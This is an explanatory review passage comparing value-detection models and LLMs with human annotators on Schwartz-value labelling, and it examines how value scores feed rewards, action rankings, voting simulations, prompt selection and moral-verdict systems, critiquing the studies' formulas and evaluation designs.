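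Epstein and colleagues used a different measure and found the opposite result for GPT-4o. Without fine-tuning, its ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.165 with an individual's, lower than the 0.201 between two people. Both figures use individuals as the target, so the comparison doesn't favour a model for being close to an average. The discrepancy may also be partly due to the teams' different prompts and to rank correlation being very sensitive to small differences in these ratings, as noted earlier.

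After fine-tuning on 600 posts with high agreement, GPT-4o did better than a single person on both measures. Its correlation with individuals rose to 0.294, about the same as that of the average rating of eight or more other people. On 1,496 posts kept out of training, its error was 0.76, compared with 1.11 for a person, and its error was lower than a person's on all 19 values.

### Independent labels for the Russian texts

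Two people independently labelled each of the 1,000 Russian texts for Chetvergov and colleagues, and could consult definitions and examples of the ten values. Their labels matched the reference label 78.1% of the time, but matched each other only 62.4%.

| Annotators' choices | Texts |
|---|---|
| Both chose the reference label | 611 |
| One chose the reference label | 339 |
| Both chose the same other label | 13 |
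| They chose two different other labels | 37 |

In 339 of the 376 texts (90%) where the two annotators disagreed, one of them had chosen the reference label. They almost never agreed on a label that differed from the reference. This is good evidence that the reference labels are reasonable, even though they came from two models.

The comparison uses texts that models find clear, so it isn't a neutral test. Of 43,165 texts that two models had both labelled, the researchers kept only the third on which the models agreed. They then chose the 100 highest-scoring texts for each value, with a limit on how many could come from one source. The best of the tested models, Gemma-4-26B, matched 85.9% of the reference labels, compared with 78.1% for the human annotators. This is weak evidence that it recognises values better than people do, because other models produced the reference labels.

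Comparing the model with individual annotators is fairer, and the published figures allow a rough estimate. Gemma missed the reference label on 141 texts. Even if both annotators had chosen the reference label on all of those, Gemma would match a randomly chosen annotator on at least 64% of texts, slightly more often than the two annotators matched each other. For the average of the 20 models, a similar calculation gives between 54% and 62%. So on these texts, which were selected to be clear to models, Gemma, the best model, agrees with a person at least about as often as another person does, while the average model agrees less often. However, the models were at a disadvantage because their prompt listed the ten values without definitions.

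Accuracy varied widely between values. The models correctly labelled 82% of the benevolence texts but only 48% of the universalism texts. They mislabelled some universalism texts as benevolence and some tradition texts as conformity. They also labelled 16.5% of conformity texts as security, but made the reverse error with 1.9% of security texts. The models labelled security texts as power about four times as often as their general preference for particular labels would predict. They confused stimulation and hedonism in both directions, at rates of 18.2% and 14.5%.

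Chetvergov and colleagues looked at six common errors and read the 62 texts on which at least half of the models made the same one. In the conformity texts, the models tended to name the safety that a rule produces instead of obedience to the rule. In the security texts, they interpreted protective control as domination. These mistakes are about the motive for an action, so a better list of keywords probably wouldn't fix them.

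Individual models can be much worse than the average suggests. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B labelled 80% of the universalism texts as benevolence. SOLAR-10.7B labelled 71% of the hedonism texts as stimulation, while Granite-3.3-8B made the reverse error on 66% of the stimulation texts. Averaging these last two models would suggest that they make both errors equally often, but neither model does.

Such errors don't cancel out when someone adds up the labels. Across all the models, the predicted share of openness values was 4.9 percentage points too high, and the share of conservation values 3.0 points too low. A researcher who used these models to describe a community would overestimate how open to change its texts are.

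### Frontier models and small fine-tuned models

Studies from 2026 suggest that a small model with suitable training can come close to a much larger one given only instructions. In the MAVEN study of societal values, Zhao and colleagues compared models on all 1,157 benchmark items. Their main measure is weighted kappa, which is one minus the ratio of the average squared error to the squared error expected by chance. Squaring the errors gives large mistakes much more weight than small ones.

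| Model | Accuracy | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-V | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| GLM-4.5V | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion weights | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-VL, 2 billion weights | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| The same 2-billion model after standard preference training | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| The same 2-billion model after the researchers' training | 0.71 | 0.60 |
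| The same trained model, asked in 14 roles | 0.72 | 0.62 |

Preference training teaches a model to favour better answers over worse ones. The standard version raised the small model's accuracy by 16 points but lowered its weighted kappa, so accuracy alone would have made a harmful change look like an improvement. The researchers' version ranks four answers instead of two and distinguishes large differences in quality from small ones. The result in the last row comes from asking the model 14 times, each time in a different role, such as a judge or a social worker, and taking a majority vote.

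The small trained model almost matches GPT-5, but the comparison favours the small model. Its 3,865 training items went through the same labelling process as the test items, while GPT-5 had only the written scoring rules. The small model may therefore have learned this team's labelling habits as well as the values themselves. It also depends on the format it was trained on, and its weighted kappa fell from 0.60 to 0.48 when the researchers let it answer in free text.

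The highest scores in the table are open to a similar objection. The three models with the highest weighted kappas, Doubao-Seed-1.6-V, GLM-4.5V and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also wrote the benchmark's draft labels. Their majority vote became the label unless the human reviewers changed it, which they did for 15.6% of the drafts. Because the reviewers were shown the models' answers, the test labels are likely to favour these models. Scoring every model against the labels that the eight annotators later gave independently to 600 of the items would reduce this advantage. The annotators' average weighted kappa with each other on those items was 0.89, well above any model's in the table, though they had reviewed the same items before.

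*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* also reports that prompted models agree with people less than people agree with each other. GPT-4.1-mini detects which of Schwartz's ten values a text expresses, and GPT-4.1 then judges the text's stance on each. On 240 examples, the models' labels had a kappa of about 0.62 with human labels, compared with 0.75 and 0.81 between the two human annotators. The sample is small enough that the 0.62 has a margin of error of roughly 0.1, so the gap is probably real but its size is uncertain.

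A model therefore seems to predict annotators' judgements much better when it has examples from those same annotators, whether it is small or as large as GPT-4o. The results are less informative about the best current models, because GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may need fewer examples or none.

### A procedure for a fair comparison

A developer who wants to know whether a value model is as good as a person could proceed as follows.

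1. Draw scenarios from the kind of text the model will score, and keep the contested ones. Give annotators the scenario and the definition of the value, but no model's answer.

2. Have at least five people label each scenario. If 70% of people hold one view and 30% the other, a majority of three finds the more common view 78% of the time, a majority of five 84% and a majority of nine 90%. Estimating shares takes more people. On an evenly divided scenario, the share among five people has a standard error of 22 points, and the share among 18 has one of 12 points.

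3. Report results for each value and label, with a table of which labels the model confuses. With 100 scenarios per combination, a recall of 60% has a margin of error of about ten points. Ten values and three labels would then require 3,000 scenarios, or 15,000 judgements from five annotators each. If that costs too much, testing fewer values is better than testing all ten with a handful of scenarios each.

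4. Compute the human baseline in the same way as the model's score. Leave out one annotator at a time, take the majority label or mean rating of the others, and score both the model and the omitted annotator against it. Score a program that always gives the most common answer against the same targets. If that program also beats the omitted annotators, doing better than a single person is too low a bar for the model.

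## Using the scores to train other systems and choose actions

Each wrong score slightly lowers a value model's accuracy on a test, but the damage it does in use depends on what the next system does with it. A classifier that takes the score as one input among many can learn to give it little weight. A chatbot trained to raise the score learns the value model's mistakes along with its correct judgements. An agent that picks the highest-scoring action will sometimes pick an action because the value model scored it too high.

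### A reward for matching a persona

Qiu and colleagues used value scores to train chatbots on PERSONA-CHAT, a collection of conversations in which each speaker has a persona of at least five sentences, such as "I like to ski". They first trained two language models, GPT-2 and DialoGPT, to reproduce the human replies. They then alternated this training with reinforcement learning, in which the chatbot writes its own replies and learns to make those with high rewards more likely.

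The reward depends on how closely the values in a reply match those in the persona. The value model gives each persona sentence p and each reply x ten scores, one per value. The program multiplies the two scores for each value and adds up the results, which gives the dot product:

V(p) · V(x) = V₁(p)V₁(x) + … + V₁₀(p)V₁₀(x).

The researchers scale the scores so that the dot product stays between −1 and +1. Suppose "I like to ski" scores 0.8 on stimulation, 0.6 on hedonism and 0 on every other value. A reply about trying paragliding might score 0.8 on stimulation and −0.6 on security, for a dot product of 0.64. A reply about avoiding risks might score −0.6 on stimulation and 0.8 on security, for a dot product of −0.48.

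For each reply, the program keeps only its highest match score with any persona sentence, r. To stop the chatbot from repeating one fact, it raises r to a power equal to one plus the number of replies matched to that sentence. Two replies with r = 0.64 contribute 2 × 0.64² ≈ 0.82 if they match different sentences, but 2 × 0.64³ ≈ 0.52 if they match the same one. The program adds up the results and divides by the number of persona sentences.

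This rewards agreement in values, not in facts. If the persona is a skier, a reply that claims to race motorbikes could get as high a reward as one about skiing. If the value model wrongly links skiing to power in both the persona and the reply, the product is positive and the reward goes up, so the reward doesn't reveal the error. A value that the model misses drops out of the sum. BERT's errors on ValueNet are mostly of this kind and rarely reversals, so a typical error should weaken the reward rather than make it penalize replies that fit the persona.

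The printed formula has a more serious problem when even the best match is negative, because it then uses a negative exponent. A lone reply with r = −1 gets a reward of −1, but one with r = −0.1 gets −(0.1⁻²) = −100. A small scoring error that moves r from +0.1 to −0.1 would therefore change the reward from 0.01 to −100. Negative best matches may be uncommon, because the program chooses from at least five sentences, or the code may differ from the printed formula. Both possibilities are worth checking before reusing the method.

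The table compares the chatbots before and after training with the value reward. "First choice" is how often the model ranks the real next reply above the other candidates. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts the real reply (lower is better), and F1 here measures word overlap between the generated reply and the real one. The revised personas are the original sentences reworded or made more general or more specific.

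| Model | Personas | First choice | Perplexity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Original | 14.51% → 16.44% | 17.23 → 16.83 | 18.74% → 18.76% |
| GPT-2 | Revised | 10.31% → 12.19% | 20.64 → 19.98 | 18.29% → 17.88% |
| DialoGPT | Original | 20.20% → 20.97% | 14.38 → 13.84 | 20.16% → 20.22% |
| DialoGPT | Revised | 15.80% → 18.83% | 17.35 → 17.01 | 19.08% → 19.79% |

Qiu and colleagues report an improvement on every measure, but GPT-2's F1 fell on the revised personas. Most of the other gains exceed the variation between five training runs, which was at most 0.11 on any measure. DialoGPT gained far more on the revised personas than on the original ones, while GPT-2 gained about the same on both. This pattern is too uneven to support the explanation that value scores help when persona and reply share few words.

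These measures all test how similar the replies are to what people wrote, not whether they express the persona's values. The comparison also lacks a chatbot trained with the same reinforcement learning but a different reward, such as the similarity of ordinary sentence representations, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from values.

### Scores as an extra input

In a second experiment, Qiu and colleagues used the ten scores to help classify emotions. The data came from EMPATHETICDIALOGUES, a set of 25,000 conversations, each about a situation labeled with one of 32 emotions. BERT turned the situation into a list of numbers, the researchers added the ten value scores to the list, and a final layer used it to choose the emotion.

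Accuracy rose from 42.93% to 45.67% with BERT and from 41.81% to 43.98% with DistilBERT. A wrong score does less harm here than in a reward, because the final layer learns from labelled emotions how much weight to give each score. If the power scores don't help predict emotions, for example, training can push their weights towards zero.

But the larger system contains two trained encoders, one for the situation and one inside the value model. The second was trained on thousands of labelled social scenarios, and its scores probably partly reflect how pleasant a situation is. Ten scores from a sentiment model might have helped as much. The baseline also looks weak, since the simpler fastText reached 42.27%, and a weak baseline is easier to improve with any extra input.

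The researchers then put the predicted emotion in front of the text given to a chatbot, as in "proud I finally got promoted!". DialoGPT's perplexity fell from 13.48 to 12.32 with emotions predicted without value scores, and to 12.12 with emotions predicted using them, so most of the improvement came from adding an emotion label. For the other chatbot, the figures were 14.74, 14.46 and 14.01, so the value scores accounted for more than half of the improvement.

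### Choosing an action for a particular person

ValuePilot uses scores to choose between actions directly, rather than as a reward for training a model. Luo and colleagues ask a user to rate the importance of six values from 0 to 1. A sigmoid then pushes the ratings towards the ends of the scale, so 0.7 becomes 0.88 and 0.3 becomes 0.12.

For each value, the decision module combines the action's score ρ with a measure of how close the size of that score is to the user's adjusted rating p′:

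r = 0.3 × (1 − | |ρ| − p′ |) + 0.7 × ρ.

The module multiplies r by a factor based on the scenario's own score for that value. The factor lies between 0.5 and about 0.73, so even a value barely relevant to the scenario still has considerable influence. Finally, the PROMETHEE method compares every pair of actions on every value, weights the comparisons by p′, and ranks the actions by how strongly they beat the others on average.

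The closeness term ignores the sign of ρ, which makes violations look milder. For a user who rates a value at the maximum, p′ is almost 1 and the formula reduces to

r ≈ 0.3|ρ| + 0.7ρ.

If the action promotes the value, this equals ρ. If the action violates it, this equals 0.4ρ, so a violation counts less than half as much as an equally strong promotion. Suppose the user cares fully about happiness and security, and the scenario involves both equally. An action with +0.5 on happiness and −0.9 on security gets roughly 0.5 − 0.36 = 0.14, so the module ranks it above an action that affects neither. Adding the original scores would give −0.4 and reverse the ranking. This problem occurs even when the scores are correct, and an error that understates the security violation would raise the action's total further.

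To test the module, Luo and colleagues gave 40 people 11 household scenarios with four to six actions each. In one, the participant has poured the last of the orange juice and notices a flatmate watching. The possible actions include sharing it, drinking it and apologising later, and playing rock-paper-scissors for it. Participants ranked the actions by how willing they would be to take them. The researchers gave the module each person's six ratings and compared its rankings with that person's.

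The first row below shows the calculated scores for ranking the actions at random. The last column is the researchers' measure of similarity between whole rankings, which averages the overlap between the top one, top two, top three actions and so on. Two random rankings of n actions score (n + 1)/(2n) on average, which is already about 60% for these scenarios.

| Ranking method | Same first choice | Similarity of rankings |
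|---|---|---|
| Random order | 20.9% | 60.5% |
| Action scores only | 32.3% | 60.2% |
| Module without the user's priorities | 31.8% | 61.1% |
| Module without the closeness term | 43.5% | 68.9% |
| Module without the scenario factor | 43.6% | 70.0% |
| Full module | 46.1% | 73.2% |
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 69.2% |

The full module matched participants' first choices 8.1 percentage points more often than GPT-5. This is a relative improvement of about 21%, not 8.13% as the paper states. The user's priorities matter most. Without them, first-choice accuracy drops to 31.8%, and the whole ranking is hardly closer to people's than a random one.

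Some of the 14 points that priorities add may come from preferences most people share, rather than from personal differences. This would happen if, for example, nearly everyone rates happiness above curiosity. Running the module with another participant's ratings would measure this effect, as would comparing the module with a program that always picks the action most other participants chose.

The test favours the module in two further ways. Participants had to mark which values each action involved before ranking the actions, and were asked to rank with their stated values in mind, so they may have relied on values more than they would at home. Luo and colleagues also used people's choices to select the 0.3 in the formula, and compared PROMETHEE with three other ranking methods on the same measure. The closest alternative scored 72.9%, so choosing PROMETHEE over it made little difference.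 A test with new participants and new scenarios would give a fairer estimate.

GPT-5 received definitions of the six values and, as examples, two participants' ratings and rankings. It came out in August 2025, and the other language models in the comparison are older, so the result doesn't show that a separate decision module beats the language models available in October 2026.

### Choosing between descriptions

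*On the Quest for an NLP-Driven Framework for Value-Based Decision-Making* (Pina-Zapata and García-Rodríguez, 2025) describes an agent that uses the 19 narrower Schwartz values instead of ValuePilot's six. The agent uses a version of BERT to estimate, from a text about each option, which values the option promotes or demotes. It then combines these estimates with its own priorities and chooses the option that fits best.

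Their way of combining values avoids some double counting. If the agent gives two values the importances a and b, the pair has the importance

a + b + c × a × b,

where c is −0.25 for values in the same group of Schwartz's circle, 0 for neighbouring groups and +0.25 for opposite groups. With importances of 0.6 and 0.5, power and achievement together count 1.025, while power and universalism count 1.175 (before the program rescales everything). An option that promotes power by 0.8 and achievement by 0.3 then gets 0.3 times the importance of the pair plus the remaining 0.5 times the importance of power alone. This calculation is called a Choquet integral. The agent does the same for demoted values and subtracts the result.

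The researchers simulated a British election in which agents chose between summaries of the Labour and Conservative parties' ideologies. They used research on values and voting to build one left-wing and one right-wing set of priorities.

| Agent | Fit with Labour | Fit with Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wing | 0.0727 | 0.0265 |
| Right-wing | 0.0636 | 0.0924 |

They then made 200 agents with small random changes to these priorities, and 98% voted as expected from their original profile. No real voters took part, so this only tests the program's consistency.

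A further simulation with 250 random sets of priorities revealed a fault in the scores. The value detector found demoted values in the Conservative text but none in the Labour text, which, as Pina-Zapata and García-Rodríguez point out, biased agents without a clear ideology towards Labour. Agents with strong priorities still voted as expected, so the fault did not show in the 98% figure. An error in scoring one option shifts every agent in the same direction and decides the votes of those who were nearly undecided.

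Such an agent also judges each option only by its description, so even a perfect detector can't find drawbacks that the description leaves out. A developer could test for this by having several people describe the same option and checking whether the agent's choice changes.

### Measuring what people value

Van der Meer and colleagues used value scores to test whether Reddit users who disagreed with each other had less similar value profiles than users who agreed. They ran a BERT model trained on ValueNet and ValueArg over 11.4 million comments from about 19,000 users, and built each user's profile by counting how often their comments involved each of the ten values.

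Because the researchers merged +1 and −1 into "relevant", the counts don't show which side a user takes. Someone who attacks tradition in every comment gets the same profile as someone who defends it, which could hide the conflicts the researchers were looking for. Borenstein and colleagues address this problem with a separate test of valence on Reddit texts.

Counting over many comments reduces the effect of random errors, which tend to cancel out, but not of systematic ones. Stimulation, which covers excitement and novelty, was among the two most frequent values in all five communities, whose subjects were Brexit, climate, Black Lives Matter and the two main American parties. These users may in fact express stimulation that often, or the model may assign it to too many comments. The researchers had no labelled Reddit comments to check this against.

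The study made 100 comparisons, using different communities, measures of similarity and minimum numbers of value-related comments. In most, the evidence favoured agreeing and disagreeing pairs being equally similar. In six, the evidence for a difference was more than three times as strong as the evidence against it. Five of those six concerned Black Lives Matter, where profiles were most diverse. With so many overlapping comparisons, six positive results are weak evidence of a general link.

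In a smaller test, 26 people completed a values questionnaire and said whether they agreed with 22 posts. Comparing their value profiles with the estimated profiles of the posts' authors gave mostly inconclusive results. Adding estimated profiles to a BERT model that predicts agreement improved it only slightly, as did adding a summary of the words each user tends to write. The small gain may therefore come from additional information about the user, rather than from values in particular.

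### Choosing prompts and steering responses

Abbo and Belpaeme used the DeBERTa model trained on ValueNet to compare two prompts for a chatbot with 13 billion weights. Both prompts asked for a short response, and one also asked for the response to align with a named value. They tried both prompts on 1,000 dialogues for each of Schwartz's ten values.

Under their scoring, a prompt gets one point whenever the value is present after the response, whether or not it was there before. It loses one point if the value disappears and half a point if the value stays absent. From the first prompt to the second, the average score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, rose from 0.57 to 0.83, and the share of responses after which the detector found the requested value rose from 55% to 82%.

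The gain is large, but the detector's scores may overestimate it. The second prompt contains the value's name, so the chatbot is likely to repeat that name or related words. A model trained on ValueNet may rely on such words because the dataset was built with a keyword search. A response that says "Security matters here" could therefore count as a success even if its advice is reckless. The risk grows if a program repeatedly rewrites the prompt to raise the score, as Abbo and Belpaeme suggest, because it will keep any wording that does so, even if the responses don't reflect the value better. Having people label a few hundred responses without seeing the prompts would show how much of the gain is real.

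Conformity improved least, from 0.44 to 0.54. The researchers suggest that this is because conformity is abstract or depends on social context. The detector may also overlook responses that support conformity, since its accuracy for conformity on ValueNet is high but its macro-F1 is much lower.

The score also treats neutral and opposed responses alike, as the researchers acknowledge. A prompt that makes the chatbot argue against benevolence scores no lower than one that leaves benevolence out. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) shows why a signed measure is useful. In its tests on ValueNet queries, steering a model directly against benevolence gave an average intensity of −3.3, as intended. But steering against conformity still gave +4.7, against humility +2.5, and against face +5.1. Targeting conformity's two narrower values, rules and interpersonal conformity, brought its result down to −1.7. A detector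 that reports only whether a value is present can't distinguish a failure to oppose conformity from a response that merely discusses it.

*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* uses scores to decide which values a response should express before it is written. A language model rates each of the 19 values as irrelevant (0), partly relevant (0.5) or clearly relevant (1) to the user's question. The program multiplies each rating by the user's priority for that value, measured relative to that user's average, and picks the two values with the highest results.

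| Invented example | Priority | Relevance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal security | +1.2 | 0.5 | +0.6 |
| Stimulation | +0.8 | 1 | +0.8 |
| Caring | +0.5 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Achievement | −0.7 | 1 | −0.7 |

The program would ask for a response that favours stimulation and personal security and gives achievement low priority. If the language model wrongly rated security as irrelevant, caring would replace it and the instructions would omit the user's most important value, which could change the whole response. In tests with the profiles of 152 real people, selecting two values still worked better than giving the model all 19 priorities. A language model rated the responses in those tests, so they share the weakness of other automatic detectors.

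### From values to moral verdicts

Sorensen and colleagues tested whether Kaleido's scores could predict moral judgements, a task it had not trained on. Kaleido lists the values, rights and duties that bear on an action, and the program adds up relevance times valence:

V(action) = Σ relevance × valence.

For the lie to a friend, honesty might contribute 0.9 × (−0.7) = −0.63 and the friend's well-being 0.9 × 0.8 = +0.72, for a total of +0.09. A user can inspect each contribution and set the weight of an unwanted value to zero.

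The sum doesn't account for how important each value is, so the number of items on each side matters a lot. Kaleido lists courtesy, respect for others and harmony against honking ten times at a driver who cut in, and safety in favour of it. Courtesy and respect are closely related, but each counts in full. Kaleido removes items with nearly the same wording but, unlike the Madrid agent, makes no reduction for related values.

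The researchers compared the verdicts with human judgements from four sources. To recalibrate Kaleido's output, they fitted a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, that translated it into each source's labels. Delphi had trained on human judgements of this kind.

| Source of judgements | Most common label | Kaleido | Kaleido, recalibrated | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 63.1% | 64.4% | 69.3% | 82.9% |
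| ETHICS | 51.6% | 77.9% | 78.0% | 86.2% |
| Moral Stories | 50.0% | 75.4% | 76.2% | 86.5% |
| Social Chemistry | 46.7% | 48.2% | 63.0% | 78.0% |

Kaleido transfers well to ETHICS and Moral Stories, which have only two labels. On Social Chemistry, which also has a neutral label, it initially does barely better than a program that always gives the most common answer. Recalibration adds almost 15 points, so the scores contained useful information that the original cut-offs discarded.

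Suppose actions people call acceptable average 0.4 on Kaleido's scale and actions they call good average 0.7. If the program labels everything above 0.2 as good, it gets most of the acceptable ones wrong. Logistic regression can use labelled examples to move the cut-off to about 0.55. It can also correct scores that are consistently too confident, which the share-correction formula can't do. But it needs labelled examples from the new task, so the system that scored 63.0% had some training on that task.

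Recalibration works with the result after the program has added the values together, so it can't separate actions that have the same output but deserve different verdicts, restore a consideration that Kaleido missed, or learn that people care more about honesty than courtesy. Errors of all these kinds probably contribute to the remaining 15-point gap to Delphi, as do labelling habits that Delphi learned from its training data.

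Kaleido's output can also indicate when not to rely on a verdict. Sorensen and colleagues measured the output's entropy, which is higher when the probability is spread more evenly across the possible verdicts. Entropy was higher for ambiguous moral scenarios than for clear ones, and higher for controversial actions than for uncontroversial ones. They counted an action as uncontroversial if people judged that at least 99% of others would agree about it, and as controversial if they judged that fewer than 50% would. Ordinary cases lie between these extremes, and a developer who wants an agent to stop and ask a person when entropy is high would have to choose the cut-off there.
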